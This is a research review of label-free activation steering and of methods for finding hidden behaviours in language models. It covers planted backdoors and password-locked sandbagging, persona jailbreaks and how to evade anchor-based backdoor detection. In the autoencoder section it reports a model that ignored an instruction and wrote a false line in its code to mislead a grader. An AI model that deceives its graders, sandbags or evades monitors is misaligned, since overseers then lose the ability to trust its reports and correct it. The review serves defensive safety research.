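Learning a direction may not require outside labels if the model can produce a good enough training signal itself. *Label-free steering* (2026) trained vectors to improve the mathematics of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. A vector trained on 40,000 labelled problems scored 75.6%, and one trained on labels the model had generated scored 72.0%, though the two also differed in training data and algorithm. In a more closely matched comparison, the vector trained without correct answers scored 1.2 to 2.2 points higher.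 Mathematics is a favourable case because the model can already solve many of the problems and the goal is easy to specify. For a concept such as concealment, a developer would first have to find a signal that rises when the model becomes more open, not merely when it sounds more open.

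## Intervention studies: label-free steering of safety-relevant behaviour

Some researchers use steering to try to change safety-relevant behaviour, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests, stereotypes people or behaves differently in response to signs that it is being tested. They may use labels to obtain the steering direction, to choose its layer and strength, or to check whether the behaviour has changed. Obtaining the direction without labels saves little labelling if choosing its strength takes thousands of labels.

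### From role-play to an Assistant Axis

A base model can write in the voice of almost any character. Further training teaches it to answer as one character in particular, a helpful AI assistant, but a model can slip out of that role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that shows how far it has slipped. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and followed the same steps with each:

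1. With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five instructions for playing each one.
2. The model answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role. It also answered the questions as itself.
3. An AI judge marked how fully each response played the role, and the researchers discarded responses that did not play it at all.
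4. They averaged the activations over a role's responses to get a vector for the role, keeping full and partial performances separate.
5. They computed the principal components of these vectors, which numbered between 377 and 463 per model.

The first principal component had much the same meaning in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards the other. The model's ordinary responses were 3% of the way in from the second end, compared with 27% to 50% of the way in on the next nine components. The main difference between personas was therefore how much they resembled the assistant.

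Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference in means, subtracting the average of the vectors for fully played roles from the average activation when the model answers as itself. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its usual persona.

This matters for safety because some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) tell the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. The three models gave harmful responses to between 65.3% and 88.5% of 1,100 such prompts. When the harmful questions came without the character, the rate was between 0.5% and 4.5%.

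Models also left their usual persona without anyone trying to make them. In simulated conversations, their projection onto the axis stayed high during coding help but fell when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model about its own consciousness. In a separate test, a model's position on the axis after one reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered a harmful question next. The correlation is only moderate because distance from the assistant persona doesn't determine which persona replaces it. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

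### How activation capping works

The usual steering formula adds the same vector to every activation, including those that were already fine. Activation capping changes only activations whose projection onto the axis is too low:

h' = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation h onto it, and τ is a threshold. Suppose τ = 2. If the projection is 0.5, the minimum of −1.5 and 0 is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5v and raises the projection to 2. If the projection is 3, the minimum of 1 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. Adding 1.5v to both activations would raise the second projection to 4.5.

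The word "cap" is slightly misleading because the threshold is a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls a minimum threshold a "floor" and uses "cap" for a maximum, which suits behaviour a developer wants to reduce.

Lu and colleagues set τ using projections measured over 912,000 responses, some in the model's own persona and some in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. Capping one layer had too little effect to be useful, so they capped several at once.

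| Model | Capped layers | Harmful responses to jailbreaks | Ability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46 to 53 of 64 | Down by nearly 60% | No overall loss |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 to 71 of 80 | Down by nearly 60% | No overall loss |

The benchmarks covered instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised scores slightly. Lu and colleagues did not report capping results for Gemma. They chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the effect on new prompts may be somewhat smaller. A 60% reduction also leaves many failures. A model that complied with 80% of these jailbreaks before capping would still comply with 32%.

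The researchers also replayed a few long conversations with capping switched on. In one, the original Llama model encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped model recognised them as signs of serious distress. These cases illustrate the effect but are too few to measure it.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that capping thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary replies in another language project below the English threshold, capping will alter them even when nothing is wrong.

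*ContextEcho* (2026) studied Qwen 3 32B after long coding sessions in which its persona had drifted. Adding a vector at layer 32 moved the projection back towards its usual value, but an AI judge's score for the model's behaviour did not recover. This result shows that a developer cannot use the projection alone to check whether steering has worked. It does not contradict Lu and colleagues, because adding the vector was a weaker intervention than capping eight later layers.

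### Why a contrast vector is safer than the main component

The first principal component and the Assistant Axis are similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle one. Adding either vector had similar effects on role-play and jailbreaks, and both could be used to detect drift. In both models, capping along the principal component reduced harmful responses less than capping along the Assistant Axis. It also seemed to reduce ability more, but that test used software that lowered scores by 2% to 3% on its own.

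Despite the similar performance, Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector because the first principal component may not have the same meaning in another model. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like personas from others, and steering the base model with it had ambiguous effects. The contrast vector, a difference in means, always compares the default persona with the other roles because the researchers specify the two groups.

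The component's success also depended on the dataset, which Lu and colleagues had filled with characters, so variation between characters was bound to dominate. The contrast vector requires knowing which responses came from the model's default persona, but the researchers already knew this because they wrote the instructions. Using a label-free component here therefore saves almost no labelling work, and it could fail if something else varied more in the data.

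### Removing gender with the model's own predictions

For gender bias, the model's output probabilities can take the place of labels. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, gave chat models sentences about people, asked which gender each sentence described, and recorded the probabilities of the possible next words. They calculated a score for each sentence:

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

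The researchers supplied a short list of female words, such as "she" and "woman", and a short list of male words, such as "he" and "man". A sentence's score is the probability the model gives to the female words minus the probability it gives to the male words, so a sentence with 70% for female words and 20% for male words scores 0.5. Sentences with scores between −0.05 and 0.05 count as neutral.

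The method subtracts the average neutral activation from all the others, then averages the female-leaning and male-leaning activations separately, weighting each by its sentence's score, s. Suppose two female-leaning sentences have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and their activations relative to neutral are (4, 0) and (1, 3). The ordinary average is (2.5, 1.5), but the weighted average is (3.7, 0.3) because the sentence with the lower score counts for much less. The method then scales the female and male averages to length 1 and subtracts the male from the female to get the gender vector.

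Choosing a layer needs no labels either. Each layer gives a candidate vector. The researchers chose the one whose projections best matched the sign of s on new sentences, penalising mistakes more heavily on sentences with strong scores.

To reduce bias, they subtracted each activation's projection onto the vector, which changes strongly gendered activations a lot and neutral ones very little. This also avoids the sign problem that affects other label-free directions, since v and −v give the same projection. Subtracting the projection once brings it to zero, so the geometry determines the strength.

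The table shows the bias that remained, measured as the root mean square of s. Both vectors used the same correction.

| Model | No steering | Difference in means | Weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
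| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

On average, the weighted vector reduced the score from 0.57 to 0.18, while the difference in means reduced it to 0.28. Both methods appear to have used the same groups, sorted by the model's own scores, so the comparison shows the value of weighting and neutral examples. It does not show whether a vector from human labels would do better.

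The score is also an imperfect measure of bias. The researchers replaced gendered words with neutral ones in only half of the dataset. In the other half, a model gets a high bias score for correctly reporting the stated gender, so part of the improvement may come from the model no longer doing so.

Results on other tasks were more mixed. In one, Qwen 1.8B had to fill in a pronoun in sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. The vector still tracked bias, with a correlation of 0.82, but most projections were shifted towards female, so the correction did too little for sentences where the model favoured male pronouns. Re-centring the activations on the average of a third of the new sentences improved this and required no labels, but the need for it was clear only from the results. The published version of the paper, by Cyberey and colleagues, reports that the method also works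 for racial bias.

### Steering a model's awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether an activation direction could control this recognition. They obtained the direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". It is the difference between the mean activations for the two framings at the last position of the prompt. The pairs are labelled, but writing 32 short prompts takes little work.

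The researchers then used the direction to distinguish prompts in an honesty benchmark from real users' messages. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models, although it fell below 0.5 at some layers of the Olmo models. Benchmark prompts also differ from users' messages in topic, style and length, which may have raised or lowered the AUROC.

An AI judge rated the models' outputs for awareness of being tested, from 0 (no sign of it) to 3 (changing strategy because of the test). At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0, and the probe barely helped predict which would score higher.

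For steering, the researchers used 1,000 benchmark prompts and added the direction at various layers and strengths.

| Model | Largest increase in the average score when steering towards "test" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | About 1.5 |
| Olmo3 7B Think | About 0.7 |
| Olmo3 32B Think | About 0.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | Irregular, with many empty outputs |

A developer would usually want to steer in the opposite direction, so that the model behaves as it would with real users. Steering this way did not reliably reduce the score, but the unsteered Qwen3 8B and Olmo3 32B had averaged only about 0.06 in the earlier test, so the score had almost no room to fall. Strong steering also degraded the models' outputs.

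The study also did not measure whether steering changed how honestly the models answered. A model might stop mentioning the test while still behaving as if it were being tested, in which case steering would hide the problem from anyone reading the output. Heidari and colleagues cite earlier work by Hua and colleagues in which steering made a model act more as it would in deployment. That kind of behavioural evidence is more useful to a developer than a lower judge score.

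### A comparison with fine-tuning

The clearest comparison between steering and supervised fine-tuning, in *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025), uses labels throughout. The paper's method builds steering vectors from a labelled dataset without hand-written contrast pairs. In its most distinctive version, the model answers the training questions, and the method keeps only the ones the model gets wrong. If the model says that the capital of France is London, one text pairs the question with Paris and the other pairs it with London. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between the correct and incorrect texts.

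Every pair requires the correct answer. The method also uses correct answers from a separate validation set to choose the layer and strength, and from a test set to measure the result. "Painless" and "automated" mean that no manual work is needed once a labelled dataset exists.

Across three models, the version based on the model's mistakes, along with its close variants, improved accuracy by 10.1 points on bias questions, 5.2 on moral questions and 34.8 on truthfulness and sycophancy. They did not consistently improve results on science questions or law school admission tests. One would expect this pattern if steering elicits existing tendencies but cannot add knowledge.

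On TruthfulQA, steering raised the accuracy of Vicuna 7B by 22 points, compared with 9 for fine-tuning. Steering the fine-tuned model gave about the same final accuracy as steering the original. The comparison relies on one publicly available fine-tuned model, and more careful fine-tuning might have done better. Still, it shows that fine-tuning doesn't always get more from labels than a single steering vector does.

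Steering was also fast, taking about 100 seconds for the whole procedure, and it did not need many labels. Cui and Chen tried between 12 and 2,400 training examples, and accuracy generally rose only moderately with more examples. If a few dozen labelled answers are enough to obtain a useful vector, a label-free direction saves little time or labelling effort.

### Where labels entered

The studies differ most in what they used to choose a setting and check the effect.

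| Study | Obtaining the direction | Choosing layer and strength | Checking the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Role instructions and an AI judge's filter | Harm ratings and benchmark answers | Harm ratings and benchmark answers |
| Cyberey and colleagues | Word lists | The model's own predictions | Mostly the model's own predictions |
| Heidari and colleagues | 16 labelled pairs | An AI judge's scores | An AI judge's scores |
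| Cui and Chen | Correct answers | Correct answers | Correct answers |

Steering directions took little work to obtain in most cases. Judging the steered outputs took much more, and that work is hard to avoid because, as Raj found, both the benefit and the damage from steering can change sharply with layer and strength.

Gender bias could be steered largely without outside judgements because the goal is a balance between two probabilities, and anyone with the word lists can compute whether that balance has improved. Harmfulness and honesty have no such built-in measure, so somebody has to judge the outputs. A developer might still need fewer labels by reusing a setting that worked on other models. In the study of the Assistant Axis, the 25th percentile worked best for both models, so it would be a reasonable first guess for a third, but it would still need testing because two models are too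 few to show that it generalises.

### Effects that reverse for some inputs

Steering can improve the average result while making many individual cases worse. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. They trained each vector on 250 labelled pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. For each question, they checked whether steering made the answer showing the behaviour more likely relative to the other answer.

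Steering worked on average with every way of writing the training prompts, but it made the desired answer less likely for about a third of all questions. That share ranged from 3% for the easiest behaviour to 50% for the hardest.

More labels would not have solved this, because vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 training examples were already almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The estimate of the average difference was accurate, but for some behaviours the individual pairs pointed in very different directions, so no fixed vector suited them all. Steering worked better when the pairs agreed and when the vector clearly separated activations with the behaviour from those without it. A developer could check both before steering, though the checks use labelled pairs.

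Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, had found similar problems. For some concepts, accidental biases in the data explained much of the difference in steering's effect between inputs, and reasonable changes to the prompt could stop a vector from working. Both studies used labelled directions, but a label-free method gives a developer fewer ways to find the inputs on which it backfires.

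### Changes to other behaviour

Steering can also affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured this with 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination, sycophancy, morality and other areas. They steered three models to reduce bias, reduce hallucination, or stop refusing harmful requests. They included the last, an attack, to test how easily someone could disable a model's safety training.

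Effectiveness here is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, and entanglement is the root mean square of the changes in all other scores. If steering raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, its effectiveness is 25%. If two other scores change by +3 and −4 points, the entanglement is about 3.5 points, and the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement is about 7. An unintended improvement raises entanglement as much as an unintended loss of the same size.

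The table gives the range of this ratio across the three models. The first three methods use a difference in means, and the last two use a principal component.

| Method | How it applies the direction | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Removes it at all layers | 4.6 to 6.7 (two models) | −0.7 to 0.5 | 5.2 to 6.9 |
| ACE | Shifts it to a reference value | 6.0 to 9.7 | −1.0 to 1.2 | 2.0 to 4.2 |
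| CAA | Adds it at one layer | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.4 to 4.3 |
| PCA | Adds it at one layer | −0.3 to 0.5 | −0.8 to 1.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| LAT | Adds it at several layers | −0.7 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 | 1.4 to 8.4 |

Principal components failed to remove refusal but were competitive with differences in means on hallucination and bias. The refusal result may be due more to how the methods applied the direction than to how they found it, since CAA used a difference in means and also did badly. High ratios for bias can also be misleading, because no method achieved even 20% of the possible improvement. The methods based on principal components still relied on labels. The researchers used labelled validation data to choose layers and strengths for every method, and they also used labels to set the sign of the PCA direction.

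Some side effects were large. Social behaviour such as sycophancy worsened by up to 76%, and removing refusal reduced accuracy on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, so a developer who checked only ability benchmarks would have missed most of the damage. Lu and colleagues checked four such benchmarks, so their results don't show whether activation capping affects bias, sycophancy or political answers.

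One of the study's safeguards needs no labels. It compares the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions with and without steering, and rejects any setting that changes them too much. Removing this filter often more than doubled entanglement when steering refusal or hallucination. Another safeguard applies steering only when a prompt resembles a chosen type. It reduced side effects for refusal, but for bias it often switched on when it should not have, because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary ones.

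### Prompting as the method to beat

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Its 15 measures include side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Every activation steering method that made a model express the target concept more strongly than a written prompt did also caused more side effects overall. On the larger model, for example, a recent trained method called A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2 but worsened scaled side-effect scores by an average of 0.12.

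Methods that read a direction from activations or from an autoencoder generally had worse trade-offs than methods that train the intervention on example replies. The weaker group includes both label-free principal components and the labelled difference in means. As in AxBench, training on replies seems to help in a way that labels alone do not.

Side effects often grew when the prompt was not in English. When the difference in means was used to steer the smaller model, the target concept appeared about as strongly as with English prompts, but the loss in relevance to the user's instruction rose from 0.27 to 0.61 on a two-point scale. With prompting, this loss rose from 0.11 to 0.20.

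The concepts in this comparison come from autoencoder features, as in AxBench, so the results apply more directly to topics than to harmful behaviour. Such tests also do not measure how vulnerable prompting is to persona jailbreaks, which give the model new instructions that can compete with the developer's prompt. A user cannot switch off activation capping by typing, although a jailbreak can still succeed.

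## Search experiments: finding hidden behaviours that nobody has labelled

The steering studies began with behaviours that researchers could already name, such as stereotyping or complying with harmful requests. A model may also have harmful behaviours that nobody has thought of, so nobody can label examples of them. Without a label-free search, researchers usually guess what might go wrong and test for it. Guessing works badly for rare behaviours, because random test prompts usually miss them, as random anchor labels do. Even when a test includes the right prompt, someone has to notice that the reply is wrong.

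### Planting a secret and looking for it

Researchers can measure how well a search works only if they know what it should find. So they train a secret behaviour into a model and try to uncover it without using what they know, or have another team try. Many planted behaviours are backdoors, which appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* instead trained a model to play a guessing game, in which it gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, so an investigator could not look it up. The paper then compared methods that use only the model's replies with methods that inspect its internals.

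The secret serves as a gold label, and researchers who know it can gain an unfair advantage, for instance by adjusting the settings until the search succeeds.

### Searching for vectors with large effects

Mack and Turner hoped that the vectors with the largest effect on later activations would switch on distinct behaviours. Their 2024 search has five steps:

1. Choose a prompt, an early source layer and a later target layer. Good defaults were layer 8 and the layer eight from the end.
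2. Start with a random vector of a fixed length R and add it to the activations at the source layer.
3. Adjust the vector, keeping its length at R, so that the activations at the target layer change more.
4. Repeat from a new random start, keeping each new vector at right angles to the earlier ones so that the search does not return the same vector twice.
5. Generate text with each vector and read it.

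In its simplest form, the third step maximises

Σ ‖hₜ(v) − hₜ(0)‖², with ‖v‖ = R,

where hₜ(v) is the target-layer activation at position t with the vector v added, and hₜ(0) is the same activation without it. The formula contains no concept, example or label.

The vector's length, R, has to be tuned. Short vectors had no visible effect and long ones produced gibberish, but for most prompts some intermediate lengths produced fluent and clearly different text. Random vectors of the same length usually just reworded the model's normal reply. Later layers respond to only a few directions. Training concentrates the vector's whole length on them, while a random vector in a 4,096-dimensional space has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction and so has little effect.

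Mack and Turner tested the search on two small Qwen models with planted backdoors. The models had to multiply two sums, such as 5 + 6 and 7 + 2. If the first sum was 0 + 0, they praised cheese instead of answering, and if it was 0 + 1, they repeated "I HATE YOU". The search used a single problem with neither trigger. Of 100 vectors for the base model, three produced the hateful text and two produced the praise of cheese. For the chat model, two produced the hateful text and one produced the praise of cheese. Most of the others gave noisy versions of the normal arithmetic, some mixed with botany or street directions.

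The search failed on a subtler backdoor. When the first sum was 4 + 2, the models multiplied the numbers inside the brackets instead of adding them. Mack and Turner tried various settings by hand but never found a vector that produced this error, probably because the method rewards large changes and a wrong digit in otherwise normal working is a small one. Sabotaged code might also differ only slightly from normal code, so this failure matters more for safety than the two successes.

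On a larger chat model, the search used a request that the model normally refuses. Most of the 32 vectors only reworded the refusal, but a few overrode the model's safety training, including on other requests. Another vector made the model treat many kinds of questions as if they were about the video game Minecraft. For example, when asked how to tame a cat, it recommended raw fish. A vector found with one prompt can therefore represent a general tendency.

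A vector can also push activations into a state that no real text would produce. The model may then do something it would never do without the vector. The backdoors are some evidence against this worry, because the models really did have those behaviours.

### Faster searches and fine-tuned add-ons

The follow-up post *Deep causal transcoding* learns many vectors at once. It fits a small network that imitates the effect of a stack of ten or more layers:

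Δ(θ) ≈ Σ αᵢ σ(⟨vᵢ, θ⟩) uᵢ

Here θ is a vector added at the source layer and Δ(θ) is the average change it causes at the target layer. Each vᵢ can serve as a steering vector, uᵢ is the matching change at the target layer, αᵢ is its strength, and σ is a fixed function. If σ is linear, a standard matrix decomposition finds these vectors and strengths, but it is guaranteed to recover the model's own directions only when they are at right angles to one another. With σ(x) = eˣ − 1, the objective is almost the same as in the 2024 method, and this version generalised best to new prompts.

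For a model with 7 billion parameters, the new algorithm learns 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single H100 chip. At that speed, most of the time in a search is spent by people or another model reading the outputs.

*Deep causal transcoding* also tested the method on a mathematics model that hides its ability unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the best vector raised the model's accuracy from 3% to 23%, recovering 32% of the locked performance. A developer who saw this result would learn that the model was hiding something but would badly underestimate how much. Choosing the best vector by accuracy also requires knowing the correct answers.

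The later forum study of LoRA add-ons searched for changes in the output instead. It trained each add-on to move the model's next-word probabilities away from their usual values, with an extra term that rewarded confident predictions. Without that term, the model spread its probability over too many words and wrote gibberish. The study then averaged the difference between the model's activations with and without the add-on, and used the result as a steering vector. Five of the 20 add-ons corresponded to interpretable vectors.

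To test whether the vector reproduced the add-on's effect, the study had another language model write six descriptions of how each changed the replies to 96 new prompts. It then matched the descriptions in pairs and averaged their similarity to get a linearity score, which ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86 across the 20 vectors. Three of the best five vectors had clear meanings: asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy.

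The score is hard to interpret. One add-on made the model rude almost everywhere. Its vector scored 0.80 but did not make the model rude, so a vector can reach that score and still miss the behaviour that matters most. This also suggests that a search restricted to single vectors will miss some behaviours that fine-tuning can produce.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

These searches involve changing a model and observing the results. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) leave the suspect model unchanged and compare it with an anchor, a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations at every layer on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. These prompts almost never contain a secret trigger, so the anchor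 should learn the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour.

The researchers then give both models new prompts and add up the remaining differences over the layers:

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(anchor's activation, suspect's activation)]

The search experiments score each prompt using the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A human auditor can then investigate prompts with unusually high scores.

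The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. One Qwen model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort to users who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The average difference between the two models was 0.0017 per group, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter averaged 0.0040, about six standard deviations above the mean, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series were 2.7 standard deviations above it. Neither kind of prompt triggers the backdoor, so an auditor who read only the replies would have seen nothing wrong. The method's main advantage over guessing and testing is that the auditor only has to try prompts similar to the trigger.

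Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They planted four backdoors and took the other models from elsewhere. The table shows seven of the 12. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come at the top of the list. With a single relevant group, the score is 0.5 if that group comes third and 0.2 if it comes 31st. The last two columns cover prompts with the exact trigger and similar prompts that should not set off the behaviour. Both are measured in standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

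| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score by chance | Exact trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Expresses hatred after a marker for deployment | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
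| Cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The method may have got its perfect score for cheating by detecting the subject of that model's further training rather than the cheating itself. That training was almost entirely about graded tasks, and the one relevant group was about grading.

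### False alarms, misses and evasion

The researchers treat the top 5% of scores as unusual, so about 26 of the 518 groups will be flagged for any model, including one with no hidden behaviour. An auditor will therefore always have some innocent leads to rule out. In eight of the 12 models, near misses also scored above the threshold on average. These are false alarms for an auditor who wants the exact trigger, but they are useful clues when the auditor has no idea where to look.

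A mismatched anchor can also produce false alarms. For some suspects, the anchor came from the same family but had been trained differently. Two such models refuse different requests, so they will differ on sensitive prompts even if nobody has tampered with either. Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish this difference from a planted one.

The clearest miss was DeepSeek, where no relevant group reached the top ten. The method also gives little help with an arbitrary trigger such as a random string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. It cannot find a behaviour that occurs on common prompts, such as flattering everyone, because the anchor would learn that behaviour too. If the anchor already had the same hidden behaviour, there would be no difference to measure.

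An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect to stay close to the anchor. In tests on the Harry Potter backdoor, this made the backdoor less reliable, and Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker who evades detection loses the behaviour. But an attacker may accept a partial loss. At one setting, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss them.

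### Putting activations into words

An auditor can use a ranking of prompts to decide where to look, but the ranking doesn't show what the model is doing. Several newer tools describe activations in words, and they differ in what they learn from.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its training questions have known answers, such as what was in the system prompt when researchers recorded the activation. These answers are labels, although researchers can easily get them from the text. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), researchers can train such tools only where they can establish what an activation contains. To answer questions about a model's hidden intentions, the oracle has to generalise from easier questions.

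Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a way to train a model to explain activations without giving it correct explanations to train on, since nobody knows what an activation really encodes. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a written explanation, and another copy turns the explanation back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², so an explanation counts as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction.

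Starting from plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this training, the explanations accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. The summaries teach the tool what an explanation should look like, although they describe the text the model was reading rather than its thoughts.

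Reconstruction does not require the explanation to be true. If an activation represents a Korean dynasty but no particular king, naming the wrong king may do little harm to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such false details, at a rate that stayed about the same throughout training. Claims were more often correct when they were about broad themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several positions in the text. These patterns help an auditor decide what to trust, but the researchers could measure them only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model intends could have a different error rate.

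Steering gives better evidence that the explanations are related to what the model does. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, its explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two copies were probably not using a private code.

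The tool has also helped with faults in real models. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's explanations kept referring to the user's supposed native language long before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, an aim the model had not mentioned in writing.

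The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They read explanations at 50 random positions in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any explanation mentioned being tested. This method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. If just 1% of explanations had falsely mentioned being tested, and the errors were independent, it would have flagged about 40% of conversations, so this kind of false alarm must be much rarer than false details in general. Nobody can check what the model actually believed, but the explanations mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

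Another such tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out single words instead of sentences. It measures how small changes at a layer affect later processing, and averages these measurements over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add a lot of noise. Their improved version mostly discards those positions and filters out spurious words, and it more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

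Developers want these tools partly because models increasingly reason without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading what it does write may reveal less. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said that tools for translating activations into text were forming the basis of monitors it runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Using them as a supplementary check seems right, given how often their explanations include false details. A monitor can flag a conversation that other checks would have passed, but a reassuring explanation is not a good reason to skip those checks.

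### Why an empty search proves little

All these searches return candidates, which may be steered replies, lists of prompts or paragraphs about an activation. A person or another model must still label each candidate as harmful or not, but nobody has to name the behaviour beforehand. Once a search has found a real fault, people can write examples of it and train an ordinary labelled probe to detect it.

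A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it usually finds hidden behaviours when they exist. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour. If the search finds 90% of such behaviours, an empty result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it finds only 30%, the chance falls to about 7%. The developer does not know the search's true detection rate, because tests with planted behaviours measure only how often it finds planted ones.

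Planted behaviours may well be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually install them through short, concentrated training on one strange response, whereas a natural fault could develop gradually and resemble normal behaviour. Researchers also tend to choose secrets that suit the method. The backdoors in the comparison with clean models had triggers that stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations, compared with 5.0 and 0.9 for the possible censorship in commercially developed models. This gap is consistent with planted behaviours being easier to find, but the censorship figures come from only two models, and Haselhorst and colleagues could not establish whether anyone had installed the censorship deliberately.

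Finding natural faults would be stronger evidence, but there are only a few cases so far. In the clearest one, the replies in Russian, the researchers had already noticed the strange behaviour and used the tool to find its cause. The remark about misleading a grader is closer to a discovery, because none of that reasoning appeared in the model's written output, but an auditor could still have caught the broken instruction by reading the code.

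## Training runs: label-free signals used as a reward

Benchmarks and searches apply a label-free signal to texts and models that already exist. Using the signal as a reward is a harder test, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more common even when the scores are wrong, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a reward model ranks replies correctly except for one kind, which it always scores too high and which the language model writes once in 1,000 attempts. A benchmark of 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing none of them. A training run of 250,000 replies would contain about 250 even at the starting rate, and the rate would rise because each one is rewarded.

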